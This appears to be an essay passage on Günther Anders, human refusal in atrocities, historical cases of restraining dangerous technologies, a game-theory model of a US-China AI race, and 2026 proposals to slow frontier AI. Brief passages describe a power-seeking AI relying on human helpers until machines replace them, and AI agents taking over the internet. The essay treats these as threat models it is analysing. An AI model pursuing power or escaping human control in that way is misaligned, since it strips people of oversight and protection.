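The philosopher Günther Anders, a German Jew who fled in 1933, thought the problem went deeper than bad government. Traverso's *Auschwitz and Hiroshima* recounts that Anders was in exile in America when he learned of the murder of the Jews and the bombing of Hiroshima. The two events shaped his later work. His central idea was the "Promethean gap", the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine. In a 1957 essay that Aphelis quotes, he wrote that "we are unable to conceive what we can construct".

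People's feelings also fail to keep up with the scale of killing. Someone can mourn one person, or perhaps ten, but nobody can mourn 100,000 people one by one. Anders made this point about bombing in 1956, in a passage quoted by Dawsey (2026). As the effects of an action grow, the person who takes it may feel less responsible for them. Anders wrote to Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had reported on the weather over Hiroshima before the attack and was later tormented by guilt. He also wrote an open letter to Klaus Eichmann, whose father had organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* discusses that letter and describes Auschwitz and Hiroshima as his two symbols of the century's catastrophes.

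Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism* applies the gap to AI. The gap could arise when an engineer changes how a model is trained, because the change may affect a billion users and the engineer cannot picture them or what they will do with the model.

But a failure of imagination does not explain Józefów, where the men saw what they were doing. It does not fully explain the Chinese famine either, since some officials watched people starve. According to *Reflexión después de Auschwitz e Hiroshima*, Hannah Arendt put more weight than Anders did on totalitarian politics and on people's ability to act. People can also act on dangers they cannot picture, such as a full nuclear war. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. Anders identified a real weakness in moral feeling, but laws and calculations can partly make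 up for it.

### How many people a killing needs

Each of these crimes and disasters depended on the work of many people. Germany relied on police, clerks, railway workers and foreign governments, and China relied on officials who seized the grain. Twelve men flew the plane that bombed Hiroshima, but more than 100,000 people had worked on the bomb.

People who take part can also refuse. In 1943 a German diplomat leaked the date of a planned roundup of Jews in Denmark, and Danes helped more than 7,000 people escape to Sweden. Bulgarian politicians and church leaders stopped the deportation of about 48,000 Jews from Bulgaria itself, although the government handed over more than 11,000 from territory it occupied.

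Refusal works best when nobody can replace the people who refuse. Suppose a plan involves 20 people, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If it needs all 20, it goes ahead 12% of the time. If any 15 are enough, it goes ahead 99% of the time. At Józefów, a few men declined to shoot, but hundreds of others were willing, so the refusals did not save the village.

AI could weaken this limit by replacing the police and clerks who might refuse orders, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Every copy of an obedient system would follow those orders. But a developer could also train a system to refuse them, and then every copy might refuse at once, which no human police force has ever done. The result would depend on who controlled the training and whether it worked.

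An AI that sought power for itself would probably need human help at first, to keep its computers running and to act for it in the physical world. Those people could refuse too, but only if they knew what they were helping it do, and only until machines could do their jobs.

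## Whether a dangerous technology with large advantages can be held back

Societies can refuse to build a technology, but Barnett and colleagues think they fail to do so when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. In The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that no technology is inevitable, and lists several that people have restrained. These examples are weak evidence unless people badly wanted what they gave up. It also matters whether they had a substitute and whether others could detect violations.

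### Human cloning

In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned one. Researchers in Oregon made cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, and a team in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, so lack of knowledge is probably not the main obstacle.

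Hardly anyone needed human cloning. Most infertile couples could already try in vitro fertilization, and a country that cloned people would gain nothing over its rivals for decades. A determined clinic could probably hide a pregnancy, as the Chinese scientist He Jiankui did when he edited the genes of twin girls and kept it secret until after their birth in 2018. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. Cloning shows that law and disgust can hold back a technology few people want, which Barnett and colleagues already accept.

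### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. Germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States could threaten any enemy with nuclear weapons instead. In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promised not to develop or stockpile such weapons but did not agree to inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was mainly from defectors, the first of whom arrived in 1989, and Russia admitted its existence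 only in 1992. Some of the program's scientists later said their superiors had assured them that the Americans were cheating too.

Most governments seem to have kept the promise, so the convention had some value. But a great power broke it on an enormous scale for an advantage that Nixon had thought hardly worth having. That is a bad sign for any AI agreement that relies on trust alone.

### Nuclear weapons

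Nuclear weapons offer a much larger military advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Lovely writes that governments abandoned most of the roughly three dozen nuclear programs they began, and that the world's stockpile is less than a fifth of its 1986 peak. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

The United States or the Soviet Union promised to protect many countries, which partly substituted for having their own nuclear weapons. Sweden had no such promise and gave up its program anyway. Violations were also fairly easy to detect, since making bomb fuel takes large plants that satellites and inspectors can often find, though Iraq hid much of its program until 1991. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built the bomb.

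This record is about the spread of nuclear weapons after their invention. Lovely also quotes the historian Philip Zelikow on the invention itself. Zelikow questions when "or possibly even if" anyone would have built an atomic bomb had the United States not done so during the Second World War. A long delay is plausible, but it is less plausible that nobody would ever have built one, because chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and several governments were studying bombs within about three years.

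### Ozone-destroying chemicals

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. CFCs were useful and profitable, but chemical companies could make substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support a phase-out. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change.

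Scientists can detect violations of the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

### Encryption

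In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition. American companies could generally export only software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found one of these keys by trial and error in three and a half hours.

Strong encryption became available abroad despite American export restrictions. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. The restrictions did not cover books, so Zimmermann's supporters printed the program's code, took the books to Europe, and scanned the pages back into computers. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption and had no substitute for it. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. For years they had kept encryption weak in many products, but they had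 not prevented strong encryption from spreading.

### The pattern in the five cases

| Technology | Advantage | Substitute | Could others see a violation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | Fertility treatment | Not easily | No known case |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons, for great powers | Hardly | Large secret Soviet program |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's protection, for some | Usually | Nine states, not 25 |
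| CFCs | Moderate | Other chemicals | Yes | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Strong encryption | Large | None | Hardly | Controls failed |

Across five famous cases, restraint worked best where people had a substitute and could see violations, and it failed where they had neither, though so few cases can only suggest a pattern. None of them shows the whole world giving up a quick, large and irreplaceable advantage, which supports Barnett and colleagues' position. But most countries that considered nuclear weapons decided against them, so even a very large advantage does not make a technology irresistible to every government.

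Whether partial restraint is enough depends on the danger. A world with nine nuclear powers is probably much safer than one with 25, because each additional power adds to the risk of war. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a single superintelligence would kill everyone. If they are right, restraint by 24 countries would hardly help once a 25th built one.

Governments have a much better chance of controlling how advanced AI is trained than how it is copied. Training a leading model takes huge data centers, which, like nuclear weapons facilities, are hard to hide. But the finished model is a file, and anyone who steals or publishes it can spread it as easily as encryption software such as PGP.

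### Two arguments that advanced AI is not inevitable

Lovely thinks AGI would be easier to restrain than fossil fuels, which supply 82% of the world's energy, because nobody depends on AGI yet. Training also requires specialized chips that very few companies can make. Governments could order cloud companies to halt training runs that break safety rules, and could apply those rules only to developers able to spend more than $100 million on a single run.

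That threshold would not work for long if training kept getting cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given ability halved every year, a $100 million run would cost about $3 million five years later, and governments would have many more developers to watch. The 82% figure also partly counts against Lovely's argument, since fossil fuels still supply that share after decades of climate diplomacy.

Another of his examples is GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The computing power to train it had existed for more than a decade, but people didn't know whether training it was worthwhile. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the delay for GPT-4 was two years. If both estimates are right, the delay shrinks as people learn what AI can do, so GPT-2's delay is little reason to expect a long delay for AGI.

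The software engineer Fernando Borretti objects to the word "inevitable" in *On Inevitability* (2026). Almost anything will happen over a long enough period, so he prefers "n-inevitable", meaning bound to happen within n years. Believing that machines will outlast humans over a million years is not in itself a reason to build superintelligence this decade. For example, if there is a 20% chance each year that someone builds it, the chance over ten years is 89%. Rules that cut the yearly chance to 5% would lower the ten-year chance to 40%, though the chance over a century would still be above 99%.

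Borretti denies that superintelligence is inevitable within ten years. He counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, spending hundreds of billions of dollars and hiring from the same small group of people. He points out that even North Korea could build a nuclear weapon, whereas only America and China are in the AI race. He exaggerates a little, since Google DeepMind also makes leading models. His point about concentration is still good, but it is stronger evidence that governments could stop the work than that they will.

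He also answers the argument that superintelligence would be too valuable to refuse. He argues that people would not receive the wealth if they lost control of the machines, and that rich countries already block valuable things, such as nuclear power, out of caution. The nuclear example is weak, because more than 400 reactors are running and countries that closed theirs could burn coal or gas instead. His point about wealth is stronger, but it will persuade only governments that already expect to lose control of the machines.

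### The race as a game

Suppose America and China can each stop short of superintelligence or race to build it. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each outcome is for each country, with America's score first.

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| America races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose America and China each choose whether to race to build advanced AI or stop, and score the outcomes so that higher numbers are better. If China stops, America gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. America is better off racing in both cases, and so is China, so both race and get 1, when they could have had 3 each if both had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

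Inspections can change the result. Let q be the chance that inspectors catch a country racing in secret, early enough for the other to start racing too, which gives both a score of 1. A country that cheats while the other keeps its promise can then expect:

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q

Cheating on an honest rival scores less than 3 on average once q, the chance of being caught, is above one third, so inspectors need not be perfect. But if each country expects the other to cheat, both will still race. When q is two thirds, a cheat scores an average of 2 against an honest rival, and an honest country scores 0.67 against a cheat. America then does better by stopping if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that China will stop too. Without inspections, America would do better by racing even if it were certain that China would stop.

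A shared belief in the danger can have the same effect. Suppose a country racing alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves both countries with −6 points, and the scores are otherwise unchanged. Racing alone is now worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2, so a country would rather stop if the other does. Suppose also that the danger rises to 40% if both race, because both hurry. A country whose rival is racing then gets −1.8 on average by racing and −1.2 by stopping. Each country should therefore stop whatever the other does, even without a treaty.

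Both countries have to believe this. If China put the danger at 2%, racing alone would be worth 3.8 and China would not stop. Borretti expects China's leaders to understand the danger as well as anyone, since they don't want to die either. That is reasonable if the evidence is clear, but leading AI researchers within a single country still disagree about the danger. But extinction is surely worse than −6. If it counts as −100, a 1% chance is enough to make racing alone worse than stopping.

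### Beliefs that make themselves true

In the version with inspections, the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do, even if the facts about AI stay the same. Both race if each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will stop, but both stop if each puts the chance at 50%. Either way, their suspicion or trust turns out to be justified.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began partly because scientists feared that Germany was ahead. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost no one else did, and the work continued even though it had lost one of its original reasons.

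Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, advises people to notice who is calling AI inevitable, because AI companies profit from its adoption. He points out that smartphones also seemed unstoppable until American school districts began banning them from schools. Those bans restricted the use of phones but not their manufacture, so they are better evidence that adoption can be limited than that invention can be prevented.

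In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". It is self-fulfilling because people who hold it will not try to prevent doom. But in the same essay he calls humanity's passage through a dangerous period "inevitable", and a rival who believes that will conclude that the only choice left is who builds powerful AI first.

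### Dupuy's case for treating catastrophe as fate

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks believing in a coming catastrophe can help prevent it. In a 2002 book on what he calls enlightened doomsaying, he argues that people often know a disaster is possible but don't believe it will happen, so they put off acting. He proposes that they treat the disaster as a fixed part of their future and act as if only their response could prevent it.

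Dupuy often retells a parable by Günther Anders. Noah's neighbors ignore his warnings, so he puts on mourning clothes and publicly grieves for the flood's future victims as if they were already dead. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that the prophecy will become false.

One objection is that if people prevent the flood, it was never fated. Dupuy answers that the catastrophe must stay possible enough to frighten people even after they have learned to avoid it. He thinks nuclear deterrence works this way, because an accident could always start the war that nobody wants, and near misses remind everyone of that. This is a risky way to stay safe, and fear, which helped start the Manhattan Project, doesn't always make people cautious.

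Amodei and Dupuy could both be right, because they are talking about different beliefs. In the game, a country is more likely to race if it expects the other side to race, and less likely if it expects a race to end in catastrophe. It is therefore dangerous to believe that someone will certainly build superintelligence, but useful to believe that building it would be a disaster. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, but denies that it is certain to be built. Exaggerating the danger could still backfire if people later noticed and stopped listening.

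### Efforts to slow AI in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement now signed by 1,386 employees, describes the same trap, in which every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, but it does not ask for a slowdown now.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading company host outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that they attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that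 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training runs and releases. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

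Anthropic has also taken steps alone. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no particular incident prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model to make future models more capable.

These steps would gain little time by themselves. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay may matter more for the work people do during it, since more than 100 employees are moving to safety work (Constantin,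 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

The waiting periods would do more because they apply to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are this short because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The year or two that Amodei wants is about three to six times as long as 126 days. All these figures depend on one uncertain model of how AI speeds up research, but it would have to be badly wrong for a 60-day wait to delay superintelligence by a year.

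Critics who fear extinction find Amodei's short waits far too timid. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares them to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when Häggström wants to stop the car. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America was serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown. If that failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead would last, so a slowdown by America alone would not be enough. Amodei's short waits might still be useful as practice for longer ones.

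None of the three serious AI bills before Congress has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In September, Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, even a law passed immediately could come too late to prevent that.

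An American law would also leave China free to race. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. But governments have not yet agreed who would carry out the checks, and a promise of human oversight is harder to verify than a limit on the size of data centers.

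### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, for example by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. In September, Sacks had asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

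Anthropic's delay shows that companies don't need permission to slow down alone. But the prisoner's dilemma explains why they might want a law that binds everyone, and Amodei says that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Sacks's question is still a fair test of sincerity, because a company that says the danger is extreme should be willing to give something up before its rivals do.

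In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that the race is dangerous but doubts that a company in the lead should write its own rules. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public 11 days before it announced the training delay, so it now has many more investors to please. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field while setting a good example also pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei admits this tension.

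A company can profit from a rule that is also good for everyone else. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, yet the ozone layer is recovering. It matters more which companies the rules would hold back. A waiting period would most hurt the company with the most capable model, which by Karpf's account is Anthropic. Requiring every developer to buy an expensive license would mainly hurt Anthropic's smaller competitors.
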